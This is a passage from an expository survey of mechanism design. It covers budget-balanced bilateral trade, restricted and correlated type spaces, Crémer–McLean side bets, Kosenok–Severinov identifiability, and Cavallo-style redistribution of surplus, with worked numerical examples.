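Each entry is the share of cases in which efficient trade needs no subsidy. Othman and Sandholm regard independent bell-shaped distributions as perhaps the most realistic, and nearly a third of those cases still succeed with ten types. But as they point out, many of these successes occur where the buyer probably values the good less than the seller does, so there is little trade to arrange. Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen (2013), in *The bilateral trade model in a discrete setting*, study a class of mechanisms in which no trader ever ends up with a loss. They likewise find that efficiency is possible only if the number of different valuations is small. The largest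 number that works depends on the probabilities.

Othman and Sandholm motivate their study partly by noting that computers can't store every real number. That isn't a good reason to expect the impossibility to disappear, because gaps of a cent reduce the subsidy by at most a cent per trade. An organiser could force traders to report on a coarser grid, but that would create gaps between the permitted reports, not between the traders' actual values. Suppose values and costs are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and buyers round down and sellers round up to Othman and Sandholm's grid, which has four types for each. Trade based on the rounded reports needs no subsidy. But even if everybody rounded as instructed, about a fifth of the possible gains would be lost, because some buyers and sellers who should trade would appear to have nothing to gain.

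## What changes when some combinations of types are ruled out?

The trade between a buyer with a value of 1 or 3 and a seller with a cost of 0 or 2 needs a subsidy only because of the profile (3,0). If the designer learns that this combination can't occur, the weakest-type mechanism meets every requirement. The two trade at a price of 1 when the profile is (1,0) and at a price of 2 when it is (3,2), and they don't trade when it is (1,2). The decision is efficient, the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, and neither trader ever loses.

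The limits on the free terms haven't changed. Their sum was already at least as large as welfare at each of these three profiles, and was less than welfare only at (3,0).

If the designer can rule out (1,2) instead, trade creates a gain at every remaining profile, so the designer can make the right decision without reports. Still, no mechanism works, because the earlier proof that (3,0) needs a subsidy used only (1,0), (3,0) and (3,2).

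| Profile ruled out | What works |
|---|---|
| (3,0) | Price 1 at (1,0), price 2 at (3,2) |
| (1,0) | Any fixed price from 2 to 3 |
| (3,2) | Any fixed price from 0 to 1 |
| (1,2) | Nothing |

Each of the three profiles in the proof is essential to it, and removing any one of them is enough.

### Paying at a report that honest traders never make

Even if the pair of types (3,0) can't occur, the traders could still report it, and the organiser would then have to add 1 under the Groves payments. This deficit arises only if at least one trader misreports.

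A buyer and seller might collude to misreport their types. Suppose the buyer's true value is 1 and the seller's true cost is 0. If the seller reports truthfully, the buyer pays 1 whether she reports 1 or 3, but reporting 3 raises the seller's receipts from 1 to 2. A small bribe would be enough to persuade her, and the organiser would lose 1. The same thing can happen when the buyer's value is 3 and the seller's cost is 2, because the seller can lower the buyer's price from 2 to 1 at no cost to himself.

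The organiser can't avoid this deficit by calling off the trade when the reports are (3,0), at least if honest reporting must be each trader's best choice whatever the other reports. Babaioff and colleagues give the general argument. If a buyer with a value of 1 gets the good when the seller reports a cost of 0, a buyer with a value of 3 must also get it at the same price. Otherwise, one of these buyers would gain by reporting the other's value. Likewise, if a seller with a cost of 2 sells when the buyer reports 3, a seller with a cost of 0 must also sell and receive the same amount. So any truthful mechanism without lotteries that trades at (1,0) and (3,2) also trades at (3,0), where it runs a deficit of at least 1.

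A lottery can remove the deficit, but it sacrifices some of the gains from trade. Suppose the traders exchange the good with probability 3/4 at (1,0) and (3,2), at prices of 1 and 2, and for certain at (3,0), at a price of 1.5. A buyer with a value of 3 who faces a cost of 0 gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 if she is honest. If she claims a value of 1, she gets 3/4 × (3 − 1), which is also 1.5. The same calculation works for the seller. The organiser never pays anything, whatever the reports, but the traders lose a quarter of the gain at (1,0) and (3,2), which do occur. The probability of trade can't exceed 3/4 at both of these profiles, because imitating the other type would then be so attractive that the buyer's payment at (3,0) could no longer cover what the seller must receive.

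The loss can be far worse when there are many possible values. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2023), in *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values*, showed that when the traders' values may be related in any way, no trading mechanism that gives both sides a dominant strategy can guarantee any fixed share of the available welfare. Babaioff and colleagues extend this to mechanisms with lotteries in which the buyer may pay more than the seller receives. Both results require the mechanism to avoid a deficit at every report, including combinations that cannot occur. If each buyer's value can occur with only one seller's cost, and vice versa, a Groves mechanism that has to balance only at possible combinations can give each trader half the gain from trade without losing any welfare.

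### Which lies have to be unprofitable?

Prasad and colleagues ignore lies that produce an impossible profile, so they define payments only for admissible profiles. To apply such a mechanism, the designer must still decide what to do with an impossible pair of reports. One option is to cancel the trade and fine both traders. Then neither trader wants to tell a lie that the designer can detect if the other is honest.

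But suppose a seller with a cost of 2 falsely claims a cost of 0, and the buyer's value is 3. If the buyer reports honestly, both are fined, but if she claims a value of 1, she gets the good for 1. So honesty is best for her only when the seller is honest too. This guarantee is weaker than truthfulness on a product set, but stronger than truthfulness in expectation because it doesn't depend on probabilities.

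Nakamura keeps the stronger requirement, so in his version honesty has to be best even at impossible profiles.

For Groves mechanisms the two definitions are equivalent, because the proof that honesty is best works for any reports. The designer can therefore use the same formula at impossible profiles. For other mechanisms the choice of definition can matter, as it does when two people want to divide a known gain unequally.

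Voting theorists face the same difficulty. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) points out that the earlier work it discusses on restricted preferences all concerns product sets. One natural set that is not a product set contains the profiles in which some candidate would beat every other in a one-on-one majority vote. A single voter's ranking does not show whether such a candidate exists.

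Ruling out profiles also rules out lies, but this doesn't always make honesty easier to achieve. *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain* (2015) excludes every profile in which all voters prefer one candidate to another, and finds that dictatorship is still the only rule that makes honesty every voter's best strategy.

### A test for any finite set of profiles

With four profiles, a designer can find the free terms by hand, but larger sets require a systematic way to tell whether suitable free terms exist.

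Suppose the set D of admissible profiles is finite and the designer uses Groves payments. The designer must then choose the free terms, one number hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) for each participant i and each list v₋ᵢ of the others' types that can occur. To keep i from leaving, this number must be at most mᵢ(v₋ᵢ), which is again the lowest value of welfare minus i's outside option, but now only over the types of i that can occur together with v₋ᵢ. For the budget to balance exactly, the free terms must also add up to (n − 1)W(v) at every profile v in D.

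To show that no free terms satisfy all these conditions, one can try to combine the conditions into a contradiction. Multiply the balance equation at each profile v by a weight λ(v), which may be negative, and add up the results. Let λᵢ(v₋ᵢ) be the total weight on all the profiles in D in which the others have types v₋ᵢ. The free term hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) appears in exactly those equations, so the sum is

Σᵢ Σ λᵢ(v₋ᵢ) hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) = (n − 1) Σ λ(v)W(v),

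where the inner sum on the left runs over the possible lists v₋ᵢ and the sum on the right over the profiles in D. If none of the totals λᵢ(v₋ᵢ) is negative, replacing every free term by its upper limit can't make the left-hand side smaller. So there is a contradiction if

(n − 1) Σ λ(v)W(v) > Σᵢ Σ λᵢ(v₋ᵢ) mᵢ(v₋ᵢ).

Conversely, if no suitable free terms exist, then some weights produce this contradiction. This follows from Farkas's lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities. A designer can therefore always settle the question with an easily checked list of either free terms or weights.

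In the trading example with all four profiles, giving (3,0) a weight of 1 and every other profile a weight of 0 is enough to produce a contradiction. The left-hand side is 3. The right-hand side is 2, because the buyer's free term for a cost of 0 and the seller's free term for a value of 3 each have a total weight of 1 and a limit of 1. If the designer rules out (3,0), these weights are no longer available, and no other weights give a contradiction, because suitable free terms exist.

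If the organiser may keep a surplus, the weights can't be negative, and the weakest-type test already shows that a single profile is always enough to prove failure. Exact balance can fail in less obvious ways. Suppose the buyer's value can be 0, 2 or 3 and the seller's cost 0, 1 or 3, but only five combinations are possible:

| Profile | Welfare | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 |
| (3,1) | 2 | +1 |
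| (3,0) | 3 | −1 |
| (2,0) | 2 | +1 |
| (2,3) | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum of welfare is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. Only two free terms have a nonzero total weight, the buyer's term when the seller's cost is 1 and the seller's term when the buyer's value is 2. Each has a limit of 0 because a possible profile with that cost or value has no gain from trade. Since 1 is more than 0, no Groves mechanism can balance the budget exactly while ensuring that neither trader loses.

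The weakest-type mechanism avoids a deficit here, but at (3,0) the buyer pays 2 and the seller receives only 1. Lowering the buyer's price at (3,0) would also lower it at (2,0), where there is no surplus to cover the reduction. Raising what the seller receives at (3,0) would also raise it at (3,1), where there is no surplus either.

The test covers only payments in the Groves family, and in this example a fixed price of 1.5 satisfies every requirement. All three worthwhile trades happen at that price, and the buyer with a value of 0 and the seller with a cost of 3 refuse it. To cover payments outside the family, the designer can treat the payments as unknowns and add an inequality for each possible lie. *Mechanism Design for Fair Allocation* (2015) applies Farkas's lemma in this way to check whether truthful and individually rational payments exist when each participant has either a high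 or a low type.

If nobody can stay out, the free terms have no limits, so the weights give a contradiction only if every total λᵢ(v₋ᵢ) is zero and the weighted sum of welfare isn't. On a product set, the alternating signs of the earlier balance test are weights whose totals are all zero. When only (1,0), (3,2) and (1,2) are possible, the totals are all zero only if every weight is zero, so Groves payments could balance whatever the gains from trade were.

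On other sets, the designer may have to check larger groups of profiles. Suppose the buyer's value can be 1, 3 or 5 and the seller's cost 0, 2 or 4, but only the profiles (1,0), (3,0), (3,2), (5,2), (5,4) and (1,4) can occur. No two values and two costs appear in all four combinations, so the test with four profiles never applies. But if the six profiles are given alternating signs in the order listed, the signs sum to zero for each value and each cost. The weighted sum of welfare is 1 − 3 + 1 − 3 + 1 − 0 = −3, which isn't zero, so Groves payments can't balance the budget.

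### Knowing roughly how much there is to gain

In these examples the designer can list the possible profiles, but Nakamura considers a designer who can't exclude any profile in advance. A group can keep the status quo, which is worth zero to everyone, or choose one of several alternatives. Each participant may value each alternative at any positive or negative amount. Welfare W is then the largest total gain over the status quo, or zero if no alternative creates a total gain.

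An ordinary Groves mechanism cannot avoid a deficit here while leaving no participant worse off. Whatever the others' types are, participant i might dislike all the alternatives so much that welfare is zero, so i's free term must be at most zero to protect i from a loss. If this holds for everyone, there is a deficit whenever welfare is positive.

Suppose the designer receives a number r, which Nakamura calls a *label*. The label is valid if welfare is either zero or between (n − 1)r/n and r. With two participants, a valid label of 100 means that welfare is either zero or between 50 and 100. This information rules out some combinations of types but no individual type, since any type of one participant can occur with some types of the others.

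Given the label, the mechanism works as follows:

- If no alternative has a total reported value of at least (n − 1)r/n, the group keeps the status quo and nobody pays anything.
- Otherwise the group chooses the alternative a with the highest total reported value, and participant i pays (n − 1)r/n − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a).

This is a Groves payment with a separate term for each outcome, equal to (n − 1)r/n for every alternative and zero for the status quo. This difference is compatible with truthful reporting if each chosen alternative beats the status quo by at least (n − 1)r/n. A valid label guarantees this, because welfare is never between zero and that amount.

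Honesty is also best when the reports form an impossible combination. If the group chooses an alternative, participant i gets that alternative's total value, calculated from i's true type and the others' reports, minus (n − 1)r/n. If the group keeps the status quo, i gets zero. An honest report always leads to the better of these results. The mechanism in effect adds an imaginary participant who values the status quo at (n − 1)r/n.

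When the group chooses an alternative, every participant ends up with W − (n − 1)r/n, however much the alternative itself is worth to them. With a valid label this is never negative. Adding up the payments gives

Σᵢ pᵢ = (n − 1)(r − W),

so there is no deficit as long as W is at most r.

Take two landowners and a label of 100. Moving the boundary would be worth 130 to one owner and would cost the other 50, for a total gain of 80. The first owner pays 50 + 50 = 100, and the second receives 130 − 50 = 80. Each ends up 30 better off, and the remaining 20 leaves the group. Other gains give the following results with the same label:

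| Total gain | Decision | Each owner gets | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Status quo | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | New boundary | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | New boundary | 50 | 0 |
| 120 | New boundary | 70 | −20 |

The label is invalid for gains of 40 and 120. When the gain is 40, the owners miss a worthwhile settlement, and when it is 120, an outsider has to supply 20.

### Why the range can't be any wider

To see whether a cleverer mechanism could work with less information, we can fix an alternative and the types of everyone except i. Since i's type is unrestricted, the total gain from this alternative can take any value from (n − 1)r/n to r while the alternative remains the best choice. Participant i must pay the same amount across this range, because otherwise i would report whichever type had the lowest payment. So i's utility is W − hᵢ, for some hᵢ that doesn't depend on i's type.

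At the bottom of the range, participant i stays in only if hᵢ is at most (n − 1)r/n. At the top, where welfare is r, the n terms hᵢ must sum to at least (n − 1)r to avoid a deficit. Both conditions can hold only if every term equals (n − 1)r/n.

Adding even one profile whose welfare is positive but less than (n − 1)r/n leaves every participant worse off, and adding one whose welfare is more than r creates a deficit. Nakamura's proof compares honesty only with lies that lead to another admissible profile, so adopting Prasad and colleagues' weaker definition wouldn't widen the permitted range of welfare.

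The label has to be more precise in larger groups. With two participants, the largest positive gain it allows is twice the smallest. With ten participants, the largest is only about 11 percent above the smallest, and with a hundred, about 1 percent.

Exact balance requires (n − 1)(r − W) to be zero whenever there is a gain. The label must then equal the gain, and everyone receives an equal share of it. Nakamura proves that no other division is possible if there are at least two alternatives to the status quo, and that adding a profile with a different positive gain makes the requirements incompatible again.

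This proof relies on a 1979 theorem by Kevin Roberts. A truthful rule without lotteries must maximize a weighted sum of the participants' values plus a fixed bonus for each outcome if types are unrestricted and the rule can choose at least three outcomes. Efficiency requires equal weights and the same bonus for every alternative to the status quo. Exact budget balance then sets the status quo's bonus at (n − 1)r/n.

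Equal division is necessary only if honesty has to be best even at combinations of reports that cannot occur. Suppose the designer knows that the two landowners can gain either 0 or 100 in total, and wants to give 75 to the first and 25 to the second. When they move the boundary, the first could pay 25 minus the second's value, and the second could pay 75 minus the first's value. The budget then balances at every admissible profile, neither owner loses, and neither can profit from a lie that leads to another admissible profile. The arrangement therefore meets Prasad and colleagues' definition.

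But if the reports show a gain of 50, no decision makes honesty best for both owners. If they keep the status quo, the first would rather exaggerate until the reported gain is 100, which would leave her with 50 − 25 = 25. If they move the boundary, the second ends up with 50 − 75 = −25, so he would rather report a loss large enough to prevent the move. This conflict doesn't arise with equal shares, because both owners then prefer the new boundary exactly when the total gain is above 50.

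Information other than the size of the gain can also be useful. A designer who knows that one particular boundary is best, and that neither owner would lose by it, can impose it without any payments, whether the gain is 1 or 1,000.

### Who could supply the label, and what does a mistake cost?

Nakamura separates the designer, who writes the rules for every possible label in advance, from an *executor*, who picks the label when a case arises. Every gain has at least one valid label, so the rules cover all cases. In a dispute between two farmers, for example, a mediator might use land records and crop yield data to estimate how much a settlement would add to their combined income. The mediator doesn't need to know which boundary is best or how much each farmer cares about it.

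The label must not depend on the participants' reports. Suppose the executor set it equal to the reported gain to try to balance the budget. In the example with values of 130 and −50, honest reports give a label of 80, and the first owner pays 40 + 50 = 90. If she claims that the new boundary is worth only 110 to her, the label falls to 60 and she pays 80.

Mistakes in the two directions have different costs. If the true gain is 80, the possible results include these:

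| Label | Decision | Each owner gets | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | New boundary | 50 | −20 |
| 80 | New boundary | 40 | 0 |
| 100 | New boundary | 30 | 20 |
| 160 | New boundary | 0 | 80 |
| 170 | Status quo | 0 | 0 |

Neither owner is ever worse off than under the status quo, even if the label is wrong. A label that is too low causes a deficit equal to the error. Labels between 80 and 160 are all valid, but higher ones leave less for the owners. Above 160, the owners don't settle and lose the whole gain.

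An executor who would have to cover a deficit therefore has a reason to choose a high label. An executor who could keep the leftover money has an even stronger reason, since a label of 160 would give them the entire gain. Nakamura leaves the executor's incentives for later work but shows how others could check the label afterwards. Honesty is the owners' only dominant strategy under every label, so honest reports reveal the true gain even when the label is wrong. But if both owners exaggerate, a correct label will look too low, and they will collect money from outside.

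Balcan and colleagues treat unreliable information more generally. Their designer may rely on experts, a machine-learning model trained on past behaviour, or instinct, with no guarantee that any of these is right. A prediction about one participant may also depend on what the others report. Participants can report any type, even one the prediction rules out, and reporting truthfully must still be best for them.

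A mistaken prediction can then make the decision inefficient. Suppose an auctioneer wrongly predicts that the bidder who values the object at 10 values it at 12 or more. The auctioneer charges her at least 12, so she refuses to buy. Balcan and colleagues therefore require an efficient decision only when the predictions are correct.

Their mechanism also weakens a prediction by a random amount before setting the payments, so that welfare and revenue decline gradually as the prediction gets worse. They cite a result by Xu and Lu that mechanisms without randomness can't achieve this in the sale of a single object, because the revenue such a mechanism can guarantee drops abruptly once the error passes a certain size.

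## What changes when one participant's type is evidence about another's?

A designer often can't rule out any profile but knows that some are more likely than others. If two oil companies survey the same field, a good result for one makes a good result for the other more likely. The designer can then use one report to check another, provided that everyone knows the probabilities and honesty only needs to be best in expectation.

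Suppose the buyer and the seller tend to be eager at the same time. The buyer is eager if her value is 3 rather than 1, and the seller is eager if his cost is 0 rather than 2. Each is eager half the time, and with probability 0.8 either both are eager or neither is. The profiles (3,0) and (1,2) then have probability 0.4 each, and (1,0) and (3,2) have probability 0.1 each. This makes the budget harder to balance, because (3,0) is the profile that requires a subsidy. The average deficit is 0.4 under the weakest-type mechanism and 0.2 even with payments that exploit the gaps between types.

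### A bet on the other trader's report

The organiser can offer the buyer a side bet. She receives 1 if her report matches the seller's and pays 4 if it doesn't. If both traders are honest, the bet is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 to her. If she lies, her report matches only with probability 0.2, and the bet is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3.

The organiser can charge the buyer her full reported value when they trade, pay the seller only his reported cost, and offer both this bet. Without the bet, an eager buyer would claim a value of 1, saving 2 whenever the seller's cost is 0, or 1.6 on average. With the bet, the same lie would also lose her 3, so she does better by telling the truth. The same is true of an eager seller, and the other two types could only lose by lying. Every type expects to do exactly as well by taking part as by staying out, and the organiser keeps the whole average gain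 from trade, 1.4. If the organiser gives each trader a fixed payment of 0.7, the budget balances on average.

In *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, Crémer and McLean (1985) gave conditions under which a seller can extract all the gains from buyers in this way. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Crémer and McLean (1988) worked out exactly when an auctioneer can earn as much on average as if she knew what every bidder was willing to pay.

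The 1988 paper also covers auctions in which honesty is best whatever the others report. In a Groves mechanism, the bet can go into the free term. Suppose the buyer's free term is 3.4 if the seller reports a cost of 0, and −0.6 if he reports a cost of 2. It averages 2.6 for a buyer with a value of 3 and 0.2 for a buyer with a value of 1. These averages equal expected welfare given her type, so she expects to gain nothing. Similar free terms do the same for the seller. With independent types this would be impossible, because a free term would have the same average for both of her types. But the buyer breaks even only on average. When her value is 1 and the seller's cost is 0, she ends up 2.4 worse off than if she had stayed out.

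### Which beliefs allow such bets?

Crémer and McLean's condition is that no type's beliefs about the other participants are a mixture of the beliefs of that participant's other types. Suppose a participant's low, middle and high types think that the other person's type is high with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The condition fails because the middle type's beliefs are the average of the other two types' beliefs. A bet that comes with a report of "middle" should have an expected value of zero for the middle type and a negative one for the other two. But its expected value for the middle type is the average of its expected values for the other two, so if both of them expect to lose money, the middle type does too.

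If a type's beliefs are not a mixture of this kind, a suitable bet always exists, and the designer can scale it up until it outweighs any gain from lying. The Groves version works for any preferences only under the stronger condition that no type's beliefs are a weighted sum of the others', with negative weights allowed.

For a participant with two types, Crémer and McLean's condition requires only that the two types have different beliefs about the others' types. The condition always fails for a participant with three types who faces one other person with two. Each of the three types then assigns a probability to the other person's first type, and one of these probabilities must lie between the other two or equal one of them. The condition holds for almost all probability distributions over types if no participant has more types than there are combinations of the others' types.

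### Who receives the penalty?

The organiser in these examples pays out when the reports match and collects when they don't. If the traders want to manage without an organiser, the seller could take the other side of the buyer's bet, paying 1 when the reports match and receiving 4 when they don't. This bet is worth 0 to him if he is honest but 3 if he lies, because his lie makes the reports less likely to match and so makes it look as if the buyer lied.

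In this example, no other payments solve the problem either. Let the buyer pay the seller a at (1,0), b at (3,0), c at (3,2) and d at (1,2). Efficient trade then requires the following:

- A buyer with a value of 3 is honest only if 0.8b + 0.2c ≤ 0.6 + 0.8a + 0.2d.
- A seller with a cost of 0 is honest only if 0.8b + 0.2a ≥ 0.8c + 0.2d.
- A buyer with a value of 1 takes part only if a + 4d ≤ 1.
- A seller with a cost of 2 takes part only if c + 4d ≥ 2.

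The first two conditions imply that c exceeds a by at most 0.6, and the last two imply that c exceeds a by at least 1, so they can't all hold. The two traders alone therefore can't trade efficiently under any rules, although an organiser who can carry gains and losses from one trade to the next could keep 1.4 per trade.

A third person with private information can change this. Suppose a broker has a good or bad impression of the market, and a good impression counts as eager. Any two of the three people have matching types with probability 0.8. So, whatever a person's own type, all three match with probability 0.7, and each person is the odd one out with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the person whose reported type differs from the other two pays each of them 2. An honest person expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 0. A liar becomes the odd one out whenever all three types match, and expects 0.2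 × 2 − 0.7 × 4 = −2.4.

This is enough to outweigh the 1.6 that an eager trader could gain by lying. The buyer can again pay her full value and the seller receive only his cost. The broker keeps the difference, which doesn't depend on the broker's own report. Trade is efficient, the payments sum to zero at every profile, and none of the three expects to lose, whatever their type.

### Kosenok and Severinov's theorem

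Kosenok and Severinov (2008), in *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*, give the general result for finite type spaces. Suppose the probabilities satisfy Crémer and McLean's condition for every participant and a second condition, *identifiability*. Then any decision rule whose average gain over the outside options is at least zero has payments that balance exactly, make honesty best in expectation and leave no type worse off on average. The participants can also divide the average gain among themselves and their types in any way. If either condition fails, there are preferences for which no payments have all three properties under an efficient decision rule.

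Identifiability is a condition on patterns of reports, meaning the probabilities of each reported profile. If participant i is the only liar, then whenever i reports type t, the others' reports follow a mixture of the beliefs that i's possible types hold about the others. Identifiability requires that in every pattern except the honest one, some participant makes a report for which the others' reports don't follow such a mixture, so that participant can't be the only liar.

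The condition fails with only the buyer and the seller. If one of them always lies, their reports match with probability 0.2, and the pattern is the same whichever one is lying. When the broker also reports, a lone liar disagrees with two people who usually agree with each other.

The proof constructs payments that average zero for each participant when everyone reports honestly. If the reports follow any other pattern, the payments give an expected loss to anyone who could have produced that pattern by lying alone, and an expected gain to everyone else. Identifiability guarantees that there is always someone to receive the penalties. The designer then scales up these payments until no lie is worthwhile, and adds further payments to divide the gain from the decision.

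If identifiability fails, every participant could have produced the same false pattern of reports alone, apart from some honest reports mixed in. Suppose payments were bets that are worth nothing to honest participants and cost liars money. Under this pattern, somebody would lose and nobody would gain, which is impossible if payments balance, because they must then sum to zero. Some honest types must therefore receive a rent, and Kosenok and Severinov show that the gain from an efficient decision can be too small to pay for it.

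Identifiability holds for almost all probability distributions if there are at least three participants and none has more types than there are combinations of the others' types. The one exception is three participants with two types each, where 88 percent of distributions satisfy it if all distributions are equally likely. Identifiability always fails when there are two participants with the same number of types.

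### Balance when nobody can leave

If participation is compulsory, weaker conditions are enough. D'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2003), in *Correlation, independence, and Bayesian incentives*, imagine a planner with two offices. The first knows the participants' preferences and calculates Groves payments, which leave a surplus or deficit that varies with the reports. The second knows the participants' beliefs and must divide the surplus or deficit among them without giving anyone a reason to lie. *Condition C* requires that the second office be able to do this whatever the amounts are.

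*Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 2004) proves that condition C holds exactly when every mechanism that is truthful in expectation has a balanced version with the same decisions. Condition C holds if at least one participant's type reveals nothing about the others' types. It therefore holds when types are independent, in which case expected-externality payments balance the budget.

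*Condition B* requires balanced bets that make every lie costly on average. A designer with such bets can carry out any decision rule, even one that harms the participants. Condition B holds exactly when condition C holds and no two types of the same participant have the same beliefs.

Both conditions hold for nearly all probabilities when there are at least three participants. With Ana, Ben and Carla, for example, Ana's reported type implies a forecast of Carla's. The mechanism can score this forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to Carla's actual report, a rule under which honest forecasts score best on average. The score sets a payment between Ana and Ben, which Ben can't affect because it doesn't depend on his report. But Ben may infer from his own type that he is likely to lose money, so he might leave if he could. Identifiability is stronger than condition C because it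 also has to address this problem.

With two participants, condition C holds only when their types are independent, and condition B never holds. Dependence can therefore make balance harder. D'Aspremont and colleagues also construct an example with three participants, each with four types, in which no balanced mechanism is efficient even though nobody can leave.

Many real types fall between independence and full dependence. An oil company's survey may predict its rival's survey, while its borrowing costs predict nothing about the rival, so bets can reveal the survey but not the borrowing costs. D'Aspremont and Crémer (2024), in *Bayesian implementation, efficiency, and independence classes*, group each participant's types that have the same beliefs. Suppose suitable balanced bets can separate these groups and staying out is worth zero. A type's excess is the amount by which average welfare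 given that type exceeds the lowest such average in its group. An efficient, balanced mechanism that everyone is willing to join exists if the participants' average excesses add up to no more than overall average welfare. With one group per participant, this is the same test as for independent types. If each type is its own group, every excess is zero, so the test requires only that average welfare is not negative.

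### How realistic are the bets?

The bets become very large when types are only weakly related. The table shows the smallest fair bet that deters a lie worth 1, when each trader has two equally likely types:

| Probability of a match | Receives on a match | Pays otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.51 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.501 | 249.5 | 250.5 |
| 0.5 | no bet works | |

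Kosenok and Severinov give an example with two buyers and two sellers in which efficient trade is impossible when types are independent. Any shift in probability between the best and worst type profiles for trade, however small, makes efficient trade possible. But their theorem doesn't limit how much the traders may have to pay each other.

In some settings, small payments are enough to induce honest reports. Kosenok and Severinov cite work by Richard McLean and Andrew Postlewaite on groups in which no single participant can mislead the others much, because the others' honest reports reveal nearly everything about the state of the world. McLean and Postlewaite's result does not require the budget to balance at every profile, however.

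Participants must also be able and willing to bear the losses. A trader with only 10 to lose can't accept the bet for a probability of 0.51, and a risk-averse trader wants compensation for taking a fair bet. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or are risk-averse. Participants who can withdraw after seeing the result also won't pay when they lose the bet. *Ex-Post Individually Rational, Budget-Balanced Mechanisms* (Severinov and Song, 2010) studies what is possible when nobody may lose at any profile of types, and finds that honest participants may then have to receive rents again.

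The designer must also know the probabilities. If types match with probability 0.7 but the designer believes the probability is 0.8, the original bet costs an honest trader 0.5 on average, so she stays out. A fixed payment of 0.5 would make her willing to take part, but someone has to fund it. D'Aspremont and Crémer point to internet markets that run the same mechanism so often that the designer can estimate the probabilities from data.

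Researchers also disagree about whether suitable beliefs are the normal case. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that they are normal only if the number of types is fixed in advance. Full extraction requires that a participant's beliefs reveal his or her preferences. Suppose a family of probability distributions contains all mixtures of its members, and at least one member allows two types with the same beliefs but different preferences. Mixing that member with another normally preserves such a pair, so full extraction typically fails. Kosenok and Severinov reply that beliefs and preferences are linked in important cases, such as bidding for mineral rights, where a company's survey determines both its expected profit and what it expects its rivals to have found.

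### A public good when the probabilities are uncertain

*Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) studies a project whose value to each person depends partly on a common shock that nobody observes. Given the shock, people's values are independent. If the designer knows the probabilities and nobody can leave, decisions can be efficient and the budget can balance exactly. The designer calculates balanced payments for each possible shock, using the method for independent types, and charges their average. Honesty is best on average for each shock, so it is also best overall.

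Hellwig then requires that honesty remain best in expectation whatever the probabilities of the shock and of the values that go with it. Under this requirement, no mechanism that treats everyone alike can be efficient and exactly balance the budget when there are more than two people. This is the same conflict that Green and Laffont found for truthful mechanisms, even though honesty here only has to be best on average.

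His argument works with three people, a project that costs 12, and possible values of 0, 2 and 11. The project should go ahead if two people value it at 11, or if one values it at 11 and another at 2. Consider what each person pays when the values are 11, 11 and 0:

- The person with the value of 0 pays 4. When the other two have values of 11, the third person's report can't change the decision, so it can't change the payment either. If all three reported 11, they would each pay 4.
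- Each person with a value of 11 pays at most 2. When the other two have values of 11 and 0, somebody with a value of 2 can avoid paying anything by reporting 0, so reporting 2 can't cost more than 2. A person with a value of 11 could also report 2 and still get the project.

The payments add up to at most 8, so at least 4 of the cost is uncovered. These steps treat the others' values as known, although honesty only has to be best in expectation. Hellwig can do this because the requirement must hold for every probability distribution, including those in which one particular combination of the others' values determines whether a participant gains by lying.

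In large groups this conflict nearly disappears. The pivot rule leaves a surplus only when somebody is pivotal, meaning that their report changes the decision. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of people, total benefits and total cost are rarely close enough for one report to do this. Hellwig proves that, as the group grows, the probability of any surplus approaches zero and each person's expected payment approaches an equal share of the cost when the project goes ahead.

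This depends on compulsory participation. Kosenok and Severinov cite a 1990 result by George Mailath and Postlewaite that if people can refuse to pay and their values are independent, the probability of providing the public good falls to zero as the group grows.

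## What can be kept when no suitable mechanism exists?

A designer who can't meet every requirement has to give something up. If a Groves mechanism leaves a surplus, the designer can accept some waste, sometimes make a wrong decision, or tell participants less about what they will pay. If it leaves a deficit that nobody will cover, the designer has to forgo some worthwhile decisions.

### Returning most of the surplus

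Suppose four heirs value a single object at 10, 8, 6 and 4. Under the pivot rule, the first heir gets the object and pays 8. If the heirs split this money equally, the second heir could increase his share by overbidding.

Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (2006) avoids this problem. For each participant, the designer uses the others' reports to calculate the lowest revenue the pivot rule could raise across all the reports that participant could make, then pays the participant 1/n of that amount. When a single object is for sale, this lowest revenue is the second-highest of the others' bids.

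| Heir's bid | Others' bids | Lowest possible revenue | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 10, 6, 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10, 8, 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 10, 8, 6 | 8 | 2 |

The refunds add up to 7, so 1 of the 8 remains. Honesty is still best because nobody's refund depends on their own bid. Each of the n bidders gets back at most 1/n of the actual revenue, so there is never a deficit. The amount left over is 2/n times the gap between the second- and third-highest bids, so it shrinks as the group grows.

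Martin Bailey had proposed a similar refund in 1997, equal to 1/n of the revenue that the pivot rule would raise if the participant were absent. The two refunds are the same when a single object is for sale, but Bailey's can cause a deficit in other problems. Suppose three people have net values of 5, 5 and −2 for a project. Nobody is pivotal, so the pivot rule raises no revenue. But if either of the first two were absent, the other would pay 2, so Bailey's rule refunds 2/3 to each of them, leaving a deficit of 4/3.

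Cavallo's rule returns nothing in this example if net values can be any number. Whatever two people report, the third could support their jointly preferred option so strongly that nobody would be pivotal, so the lowest possible revenue is always zero.

### How large can the refunds be?

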